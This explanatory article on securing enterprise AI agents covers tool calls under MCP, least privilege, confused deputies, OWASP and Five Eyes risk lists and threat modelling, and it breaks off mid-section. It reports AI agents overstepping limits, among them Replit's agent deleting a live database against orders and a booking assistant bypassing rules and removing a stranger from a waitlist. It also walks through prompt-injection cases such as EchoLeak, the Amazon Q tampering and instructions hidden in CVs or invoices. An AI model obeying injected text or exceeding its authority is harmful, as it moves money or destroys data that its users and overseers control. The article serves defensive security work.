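# Security frameworks for AI agents in enterprises: risk analysis, tool-call checks, caller identity and least privilege

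## How an agent calls a tool, and where a company can intervene

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. A tool is software that the model can call by name, such as a database query, a mail program or a payment service. Companies now give agents clerical and technical work, along with access to mailboxes, customer records and money. Most of the ideas for securing that access are decades old. The new difficulty is that an agent chooses its next step based on what it reads, which includes text written by strangers.

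*Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for security managers, compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and asks someone when a detail looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice, chooses among its tools and adapts when something is missing. In the example, the agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices, and tries to renew it. An agent can have permission for each part of an action without having permission for the whole action. Here, the vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

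In an invented example, simpler than OpenAI's, an invoice agent in a company's accounts department has four tools: `read_invoice`, `lookup_vendor`, `send_email` and `create_payment`, which is limited to €5,000 per payment. Dana, a clerk, asks the agent to pay the supplier Norvik €3,200 for invoice 4417.

### The path of one call

The model only produces output for other software to act on. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Software called the harness receives the tool call, passes it on and returns the result to the model. The harness also supplies the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output.

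Before the model can ask for a tool, the harness has to tell it which tools exist. A common standard for finding out is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and which SecurityWeek, in *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, describes as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. In the terms of the Model Context Protocol, the application around the model is a host. It opens connections to servers, which offer the tools, and it is also the place for security policy and the user's consent. The host's client sends a server the request `tools/list`, and the server returns a description of each tool. The payment server's answer might contain this one, in the format of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

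```json
{
  "name": "create_payment",
  "description": "Pays a supplier from the company account. Use after read_invoice and lookup_vendor. Limit: 5,000 euros a payment.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice": { "type": "string" },
      "vendor": { "type": "string" },
      "account": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_eur": { "type": "number", "maximum": 5000 }
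    },
    "required": ["invoice", "vendor", "account", "amount_eur"]
  }
}
```

A tool description consists of the tool's name, free text and argument schema, all of which go into the model's context. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the interface combines the tool definitions with the company's own instructions to build a system prompt, the opening text that tells the model how to behave. OpenAI similarly places the definitions in the system message, according to its *Function calling*. Text written by a tool's developer therefore appears alongside the company's instructions. Anthropic also urges developers to write long descriptions that cover when to use the tool and when not to, and rates this as by far the most important factor in how well tools work. Because descriptions are meant to steer the model, an attacker who gets to write one can steer it too, which is known as tool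 poisoning.

Dana now makes her request. The model first emits a call to `read_invoice` with the number 4417. The harness runs it and sends the model the whole conversation again, this time with the text of the invoice at the end. The model asks for Norvik's record through `lookup_vendor`, receives it in the same way, and then emits the call that moves money. Leaving out some bookkeeping fields, the harness sends this to the payment server:

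```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "4417",
      "vendor": "Norvik",
      "account": "NO9386011117947",
      "amount_eur": 3200
    }
  }
}
```

The tool runs under a credential, a key or token that the payment system accepts. It may be Dana's, the agent's own, or one that the whole accounts department shares. In the simplest set-up, the payment system receives only the credential and the four arguments, so it has no record of what Dana asked for. The result goes back into the context, the model calls `send_email` to tell Dana, and the loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call.

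The €5,000 limit appears twice in the description, once in prose and once as a `maximum` in the schema. The model will usually keep to the limit because the description is part of its input, but the limit is enforced only if software on the receiving side checks the amount. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs and have proper access controls, but the company has to find out whether a particular server does so.

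One model response can contain several tool calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the customer's application normally learns of a call only after it has finished. The company can leave such a tool switched off, but it can't intercept an individual search.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. Invoice 4417 could contain a prompt injection too, if someone had added a line that addresses the invoice agent and names a different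 bank account.

This happens because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Dana's request, the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and the invoice are all in that sequence. The harness can label each part, and developers can train a model to follow the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

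Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field of a web page and the database executes them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. They fix the structure of the query before inserting the visitor's input, so the database cannot parse the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar by which a parser can tell code from data, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix.

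*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space without an enforced separation between them. The theorem does not apply to architectures that enforce such a separation, and it does not show how often attacks succeed against a well-trained model.

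*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the product, but the patch closed only one route of attack. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

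*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even a solution that separated instructions from data would probably not be enough, because false data can still reach the arguments of a tool call. If a thief changes the account number on Norvik's invoice without adding any instruction, an agent that obeys only Dana may still pay the thief. OpenAI's developer guide recommends not making the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. The guide offers this as a way to make tools easier for a model to use, but it is also a partial remedy for this fraud, which is older than agents. If `create_payment` had no `account` argument, and ordinary code took the account from the vendor record, nothing written on the invoice could redirect the money to an account outside the company's records.

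David C argues that a successful injection could, at worst, do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He therefore recommends putting most of the design effort into deterministic checks, which are fixed rules outside the model that give the same decision on the same input. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

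### Who is asking, and with what authority

The vocabulary for such rules comes largely from the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard must verify who is making a request, which is authentication, and know what that requester may have. Granting that access is authorisation. The party that receives the grant is a principal, which may be a person or a program. The tutorial also defines the principal as the unit of accountability, so a credential that a whole department shares is a poor one.

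People easily confuse a caller's identity with its permissions, since a login often settles both at once. For an agent, these are separate questions. A valid token can establish that the request comes from the invoice agent, but not necessarily that the agent may pay Norvik €3,200 this afternoon. The subscription renewal in OpenAI's example went wrong on the question of permission.

Least privilege, from the same tutorial, is the rule that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. It limits the damage from both errors and attacks. If Dana asks an agent only to summarise invoices, the agent does not need `create_payment`, and without that tool, text on an invoice cannot cause it to make a payment.

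Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance published in May 2026 by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, lists the same mistake among the risks of AI agents. Some systems evaluate permissions only once, at start-up, so an attacker can later exploit an "allow" that is out of date. The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it natural to check each call, because every request is self-contained (*Architecture*, 2026). If a server gives the agent a reference to an open shopping basket, for example, MCP treats that reference only as a name,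 and the server should check the caller's authority over the basket on each call.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operating system allowed the compiler to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy concluded that the compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and no way to specify which one it meant to use for each file.

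A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use authority that they lack themselves. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere on the company's machines. An insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Hardy could fix his compiler by giving it capabilities, which are references that name a file and carry the right to write to it, so that users could pass on only the rights they had. David C doubts that anyone can fix a language model in this sense and calls it "inherently confusable". The model receives both the invoice and the clerk's request as text, and if it mistakes text in the invoice for the clerk's instructions, it will use the company's payment rights on behalf of whoever wrote the invoice.

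### Four points on the path

A company that cannot make the model reliable can still add safeguards along a tool call's path. In the invoice 4417 example, there are four places to add one.

| Point | Moment | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Admission of the tool | before its description enters the context | Is this the payment server that someone reviewed, with the description they reviewed? |
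| Identification of the caller | when a request arrives at the agent, and when the agent's request arrives at a server | Is this the invoice agent, and is it acting for Dana? |
| Grant of authority | when the task begins | What may the agent do for this task, up to what amount and for which supplier? |
| The call | after the model emits it and before the tool runs | Does this payment, to this account, fall within the grant? |

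In the case of the invoice with the altered account number, a review of the payment tool at admission finds nothing because the tool is not malicious. An identity check finds nothing either, because the caller is the real invoice agent, acting for the real Dana. A narrow grant limits the loss to one payment of €3,200 but does not prevent it. Only a check on the call itself examines the account number. That check still depends on the earlier controls. It cannot judge whether a payment falls within the grant if nobody recorded a grant, or if the agent's messages carry no proof of whose task this is, which delegation tokens can provide.

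The first point also needs revisiting, because under the Model Context Protocol a server may change its list of tools. The server should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes.

The natural place to check a tool call is a gateway, a component outside the model that every call must pass through and that can refuse it. A system prompt that forbids payments to unknown accounts can't replace this check, because the model reads it in the same context as the invoice, whose text can also influence what the model does. A person can also check calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that someone always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the form of approval to each application. Most of this work falls to the company and its suppliers. According to SecurityWeek, the MCP revision dated 28 July 2026 moved critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform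 operators. The protocol's maintainers plan the next version for 30 March 2027.

### What a security framework is

A security framework links the controls at these four points to the risks they limit, so that each serious risk has a control, a person accountable for that control, and a test that would reveal its failure. OpenAI similarly says that a threat model, the analysis on which the rest of the framework is based, should connect the task the company authorised with the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority the agent can use, then name the controls and their accountable owners. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise companies to do this within their existing cyber security framework, since an agent runs on the same networks as the company's other systems and is open to many of the same attacks.

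One entry for the invoice agent might cover the risk that a forged account number on an invoice sends money to a thief. As a control, the gateway compares the account in every `create_payment` call with the vendor record and refuses the call if they don't match. This control depends on accurate vendor records, so its owner should be whoever is responsible for those records, probably the head of accounts payable rather than the team that built the agent. To test the control, someone gives the agent an invoice with a wrong account number, then checks the payment system to confirm that no money left, rather than relying on the agent's report that it refused the payment.

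## Which risks are specific to agents

Some risks exist only because a model chooses actions and has the authority to carry them out. These need separate attention because older controls are the least likely to catch them. Much of what else could go wrong with the invoice agent is familiar. The payment server may have a bug, or the model may misstate a figure in its message to Dana. Companies had software bugs and chatbots that misstated figures before they had agents, so someone probably deals with both already.

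### A definition and three hard cases

The US standards agency NIST drew a similar line in January 2026, when it asked the public how to secure agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* covers systems that can change "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside the agent system. It excludes ordinary chatbots and systems that only retrieve documents and answer from them. NIST also sets aside risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms, and concentrates on those that come from the model. These include prompt injection and other attacks through hostile data, backdoors deliberately built into a model, and harm from a model that nobody has tampered with, for example when it follows the literal wording of a goal in a damaging way.

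NIST's definition classifies systems, but a team also has to classify individual risks. A risk is specific to agents if the harm comes from an action that a model selected and that the agent's authority made possible. Two thought experiments can test this. The first removes the agent's tools, so that it can only produce text. If the harm could still occur, it is a generative-AI risk, such as false output or leaked context. The second restores the tools but replaces the model with a conventional program that follows a fixed script. If the harm could still occur, it is an ordinary software flaw. If the harm could occur in neither case, the risk is specific to agents.

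A risk is specific to agents when it depends on both the model's judgment and its access to tools. For example, an agent might pay a disputed invoice because it read an email and concluded that the dispute was over. Without tools it could not have paid, and a fixed script would have stopped at the word "disputed". By contrast, a model can give Dana a wrong figure without using any tools, and a payment server that ignores its own €5,000 maximum is just as faulty when a fixed script calls it.

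Some risks are harder to classify, such as a company's chatbot revealing a confidential price list. If the company put the list in the chatbot's context, the leak is a generative-AI risk. If the chatbot found the list with a search tool that returns confidential files to any visitor, the fault lies in the tool's access control, and an ordinary search box would leak the same files. The leak is specific to agents if the agent acts as a confused deputy, meaning that an outsider's text steers the model into fetching the list with the access of an employee who may read it, and then passing it on. A team that applied NIST's "external state" test to each action would miss the fetching step, because reading a file changes nothing.

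An agent can delete customer records by mistake without an attacker being involved. If the model called the database tool to delete one record and the tool deleted the whole table, the cause is an ordinary bug. If the model misclassified the records as duplicates and called the tool to delete them, the conventional software worked correctly and the risk is specific to agents. A chatbot could make the same error, but it would only produce a false statement. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes this kind of agent failure as a system "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

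A thief who steals the invoice agent's API key, the secret string that identifies it to the payment system, can make payments without involving the model. This is ordinary misuse of a stolen credential, and the usual remedies apply, such as short-lived keys and quick revocation. But if the thief got the key through an injected instruction that made the agent open a configuration file and send it out, the theft was specific to agents, even though the later payments were not. Either way, the payment log will attribute the payments to the agent, so investigators could waste days examining the behaviour of a model that didn't make them.

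Published lists of agentic risks generally include stolen credentials, which also threaten systems without agents. Including them makes sense in a checklist for people securing a whole deployment, but counting "agent incidents" the same way would overstate how much is new.

### Three ways of sorting the risks

OWASP (2025) released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025, after working on it for more than a year with over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. A board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the draft. The list is therefore an expert consensus, and many of the experts work for companies that sell security products. The table shows the ten entries, with invented examples from an accounts department based on Microsoft's one-line descriptions.

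| Code | OWASP's name | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Text on an invoice gets the agent to pay a different account. |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses `send_email`, a legitimate tool, to send one supplier another supplier's bank details. |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | A colleague without payment rights gets the agent to pay a bill for him. |
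| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the payment server contains malicious code. |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The company adds a tool that runs code, and the agent uses it to run a program hidden in an attachment. |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | The agent saves a false note that Norvik has changed banks, and relies on it next month. |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from the purchasing agent reports an order as approved. |
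| ASI08 | Cascading failures | The agent misreads a currency, and the budgeting and ordering agents act on the wrong sum. |
| ASI09 | Human–agent trust exploitation | Dana approves a bad payment because the agent's summary sounds authoritative. |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent starts splitting large payments to stay under its limit, although nobody asked it to. |

The list is based on "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency goes further than least privilege because it limits how much an agent decides alone as well as what it can reach. For example, requiring Dana's approval for payments over €1,000 reduces the invoice agent's agency even though it keeps the `create_payment` tool.

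OWASP's older list, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, covers software built on large language models in general. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), this list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats the model as an actor. A company that uses agents needs both lists, because an agent also contains a model.

Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking relied on practitioners' judgment alone. For the edition published in August (OWASP, 2026), the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. Automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them, about 86%, to sort them by type of risk. Practitioners' votes count for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders did not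 want one noisy year of data to override the experts, but they wanted the data to be able to move an entry when it differed widely from what the experts believed.

Prompt injection stayed first and disclosure of sensitive information second, while excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes excessive agency mainly to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, gives the example of a mail assistant that only needs to read messages but has a plugin that can also send them. A malicious email can then make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. Quoted in OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity considers excessive agency the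 risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote. On incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection, or if most injections hit private systems whose owners never publish anything. The data aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

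Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the top in the incident record but near the bottom among practitioners, and it finished seventh. Invicti attributes the low practitioner ranking to many teams still picturing a user who believes a wrong answer, when that answer may now go straight into a tool call. For a company with agents, seventh place is probably too low.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the emphasis on excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own weaknesses, so restricting that agency makes the system less secure. He also doubts that more approval steps will help, since an agent generates new behaviour on each run and nobody can approve that in advance. This objection is fair for a one-time review of the agent but weaker for checks on individual calls, because a gateway can refuse a payment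 to an unknown account even if nobody predicted why the agent would propose it.

The third classification comes from the guidance by ASD's ACSC and its partners, six cyber agencies from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The agencies sort risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario, but they don't rank them or estimate how common they are.

Their privilege scenario resembles the invoice agent example. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only when it first deploys it. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The log records these as a trusted agent's actions, which delays detection. In the design and configuration scenario, a company connects a third-party scheduling component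 to its customer support agent without a proper review. An attacker gets in through that component and, because the company has not separated its agents from one another, moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies' examples of behaviour risks are an agent that deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to, and one that disables security updates because its task is to maximise uptime and updates require a restart. Their structural scenario involves several agents that plan, retrieve and execute. A small flaw makes them pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results that others accept as true, and one picks a malicious tool that compromises another agent. In the accountability scenario, a group of agents produces a wrong outcome, such as a mistaken payment approval. Nobody can establish which agent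 or design choice was at fault, because each agent made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented.

These categories overlap. The deletion of the firewall logs is also a case of excessive privilege, and a team that classifies it as a behaviour problem may try to fix the model when it should fix the permissions.

### Where the classifications agree

| What goes wrong | OWASP's agentic list | OWASP's LLM list (2026) | The agencies' categories |
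|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text redirects the agent | ASI01 | LLM01, prompt injection | Behaviour |
| The agent has more authority than its task needs | ASI03 | LLM03, excessive agency | Privilege |
| A tool or component is malicious | ASI04 | LLM04, supply chain | Structural; design and configuration |
| The agent does harm without an attacker | ASI02 and ASI10, in part | LLM03; LLM07, misinformation | Behaviour |
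| One fault spreads through several agents | ASI08 | No entry of its own | Structural |
| A person trusts the agent's account too readily | ASI09 | LLM07, in part | No category of its own |
| Use of computing resources runs out of control | No entry of its own | LLM06, unbounded consumption | Structural |
| Nobody can establish which agent caused the harm | No entry of its own | No entry of its own | Accountability |

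All three cover hostile text, excess authority and untrustworthy components. Their makers worked in different ways but not in isolation, since OWASP's review board included government staff and the agencies refer readers to OWASP. These shared risks are still a reasonable place for a team to start.

The gaps matter most to a team that relies on only one list. OWASP's agentic list has no separate entry for runaway costs, although that risk rose from tenth to sixth on its LLM list, the largest rise of the year. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an attacker or a loop can cause one request to an agent to set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Neither OWASP list has a heading for accountability. The agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions, but they have no heading for the risk that a tired or trusting person approves whatever the agent proposes.

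The invoice with the altered account number does not fit neatly into any of the three lists. It contains no instruction, so the agent's goal stays the same, and the agent may have exactly the tools it needs. The closest entry is probably ASI02, which Microsoft describes as including manipulated tool outputs. A team that searched the lists only for prompt injection would miss this fraud.

### Four incidents

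In the EchoLeak attack, hidden text in an outsider's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot draw on other mail and files, because Copilot has the same access as the employee using it. The employee's software could then leak the data by automatically fetching a link in Copilot's answer. Aim Security reported the flaw in 2025, and Microsoft said it had affected no customers. OWASP (2025) lists EchoLeak under goal hijack. Copilot changed no records, but it would have had little to leak without access to the employee's mail and files.

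In July 2025, an attacker tampered with an official release of Amazon Q's code editor extension, adding an instruction for the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error kept the code from running. If it had run, the agent would have acted with the developer's rights on the computer and any cloud credentials stored there. OWASP lists the case as an example of tool misuse, but it is equally a supply chain attack because the instruction came in a tampered release. Reviewing the release or limiting what the agent could delete might have stopped the attack.

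Replit's coding agent deleted a live database that same month, with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent still had write access to the live database, so nothing enforced his instruction. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, matches the incident to ASI10, rogue agents. That label focuses on the agent's behavior, but Replit's remedy limits the agent's access, which protects live data however the agent behaves.

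*ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (Technology Decisions, 2026) describes an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for a user in Australia in August 2026. Without the user's approval, the assistant made changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without approval, and could not undo the removal. It is unclear from the article what credentials the agent held. If an ordinary member's login was enough, any member could have removed a stranger from the list, and the gym had an ordinary software flaw. From the user's side, the risk was still specific to agents, because a model chose to exploit the flaw without being asked.

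These four cases provide little evidence of how often agents cause harm, and neither EchoLeak nor the Amazon Q attack led to any known loss. They are more useful for understanding agents' authority. Copilot, Amazon Q and Replit's agent all had legitimate access, so nobody needed to steal a user's password.

Mistakes that involve no attacker also become a security problem when agents handle a large volume of work. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary of the responses to NIST's request, reports that Princeton researchers argued critical infrastructure needs systems that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. An invoice agent that was right 99.9% of the time would still get ten payments wrong in every 10,000.

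### Whether agents need a framework of their own

The argument for a separate framework has four premises:

1. An agent selects its own actions, while traditional software executes instructions that a programmer fixed in advance.
2. A company that uses an agent therefore has to trust its judgment as well as its execution.
3. Existing security frameworks deal with intruders and malfunctions, and have little to offer when an authorised agent, working normally, makes a harmful choice.
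4. Additions to those frameworks cannot close the gap.

The think tank CNAS (2026) made the points about selection and judgment in its comments to NIST and added that the field lacks mature frameworks for this shift. The conclusion that agents require their own framework depends on the other two premises.

Agents select their actions, though some have far more choice than others. A company has to trust an agent's judgment only on decisions that the company's controls leave open. If ordinary code takes the account number from the vendor record, the agent can't choose the wrong account, but the company still has to trust its judgment about which invoices to pay, and no fixed rule will settle every disputed bill.

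The claim about existing frameworks has some support but overstates the gap. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents. But least privilege covers honest errors as well as attacks, and companies have long required a second signature on large payments because authorised employees make mistakes.

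The main disagreement is over whether additions to existing frameworks are enough. The agencies think so, because they regard AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems". A company that keeps AI security inside its existing framework can use proven methods and govern all its systems consistently. The procurement scenario also supports this approach, because the attack starts with an ordinary compromised tool and ends with payments by an agent. If separate teams monitored the tool and the agent, each would see only half of the attack.

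The agencies describe threat intelligence and evaluation methods for agents as immature. They consider it insufficient to analyse a system's components one at a time when the danger comes from interactions, so they recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, an existing method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice is hard to reconcile with letting an agent make payments, and it suggests that the agencies do not think current frameworks are ready for such an agent.

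Most of those who responded to NIST took a similar view. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents present novel threats, that security concerns hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cyber security remain relevant but need adapting. Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed more than 80 substantive comments and found that the most common position was a preference for extending existing frameworks. Many of the same respondents regard agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots. These views are compatible because an existing framework can be extended with new controls for new kinds of threat.

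However, the respondents were self-selected and include large technology companies and trade associations that would bear the cost of a new regime. Their agreement is better evidence of what industry would accept than of what works. Wallsten and Oh Lam also warn that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in effect, since courts, insurers and government buyers adopt them as benchmarks, and that a standard built around one company's design can shut out others. That could happen as easily with an extension to an old framework as with a new one.

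On balance, the agencies have the stronger case, provided that companies make the additions. Expanding the definition of an incident to include harmful actions by an authorised agent is one of the most useful additions and one of the easiest. If the invoice agent pays a disputed €3,200 bill with a valid credential and within its limit, an incident procedure that starts from unauthorised access will not apply, and the payment may pass for a bookkeeping error. Under the broader definition, someone would preserve the logs and suspend the agent's access to `create_payment` before it pays another disputed bill.

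## From a list of risks to a set of controls

The OWASP and Five Eyes lists cover agents in general, so a company whose agent books meeting rooms starts from the same entries as one whose agent pays suppliers. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) argues that these lists describe classes of problem without showing a company how one of them would affect its own data or money. To find that out, a team has to look at what its own agent can do and who can influence it.

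### Three measures of potential harm

OpenAI's guide proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is everything the agent could read, change or do, and everywhere it could send data or money. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with all enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

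The invoice agent's reachable surface includes every invoice and vendor record its tools can read and every address that `send_email` accepts. As long as the model fills in the account number, the surface also includes any bank account the payment system can pay.

The €5,000 limit on each payment does not cap the total loss, because nothing limits the number of payments. At 60 payments an hour, an agent misled by a thief could pay out €300,000 in an hour without anyone's approval. A daily cap of €20,000 would stop it after four such payments, or about four minutes.

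How much the cap helps depends on what happens when the agent reaches it. If the cap resets automatically at midnight, the agent can continue without anyone's approval, and a theft that starts on Friday evening can reach €80,000 by Monday morning. If a manager has to release each further €20,000, the maximum completed effect is €20,000. The blast radius can still be much larger if the manager sees only a total and nobody compares payments with invoices until the end of the month. A thief could then take €20,000 on each of 20 working days, €400,000 in all, with the manager approving each release.

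However, the cap leaves room for only six invoices of Norvik's size a day, so a department that pays most of its suppliers at the end of the month would reach it with legitimate payments.

Harm from disclosure is harder to quantify. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them in another permitted way.

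### Threat modelling when the agent is also an actor

Threat modelling is a structured search for what could go wrong with a system. A team usually draws a data flow diagram of the programs, data stores and people involved, and marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. The team then goes through the diagram with a checklist. One of the best-known checklists is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. The name stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

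*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, applies STRIDE to an agent that books business trips. In the simplest version, the agent only passes requests to an internal database. STRIDE is sufficient there, because an ordinary program in the agent's place would face much the same threats. Once the agent chooses flights and deals with outside vendors, STRIDE becomes harder to apply. It works best when each part of a system has a fixed role, and an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

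OpenAI likewise advises companies to consider an agent as an actor within the enterprise as well as a service. One way to do this is to draw the agent twice, first as a component that could be attacked, for example by a stranger posing as Dana, and then as an actor, to ask what harm it could do to other systems. In one version of Bishop Fox's example, the agent can write to the database of travel approvals, so it could approve its own bookings. This is easy to miss on a diagram that shows the agent only as a component, because the connection looks routine. According to Bishop Fox, some organisations now start by assuming that their own agents are insider threats.

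In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) argues that STRIDE is also too narrow to cover threats such as poisoned training data and interactions between agents. His alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace where agents meet users and other agents, and lists threats for each. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands the seven layers to ten. These fall into three domains, named in the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026): infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; agency, environment and execution; and governance and accountability.

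The layers are useful for reminding a team to check parts it might skip, such as a monitoring tool that leaks the data it records. They are less useful for classifying risks. Bishop Fox places excessive permissions in the security and compliance layer in one example and in the infrastructure layer in another, which it also classes as tampering under STRIDE. The remedy is to remove the agent's write access, whichever label is used.

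MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a recent project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. New versions now come out monthly, and a filter separates mature techniques from emerging ones. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a companion report called SAFE-AI maps ATLAS threats to the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. A company that already uses that catalogue can therefore match an attack to a control its auditors recognise. ATLAS covers adversaries, so it is little help with an agent that does harm without being attacked.

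### Working backwards from the harm

Van hamme and colleagues first ask the business how bad it would be if each asset were disclosed, altered or unavailable, and then draw an attack tree for each serious harm. The harm is at the root, the objectives an attacker must achieve are below it, and the alternative routes to each objective are below that objective. An attacker will take the easiest route, so an objective is as likely as its most likely route. The harm requires every objective, so it is only as likely as the least likely one. The analysts rate likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high and combine them into a score from 1 to 9.

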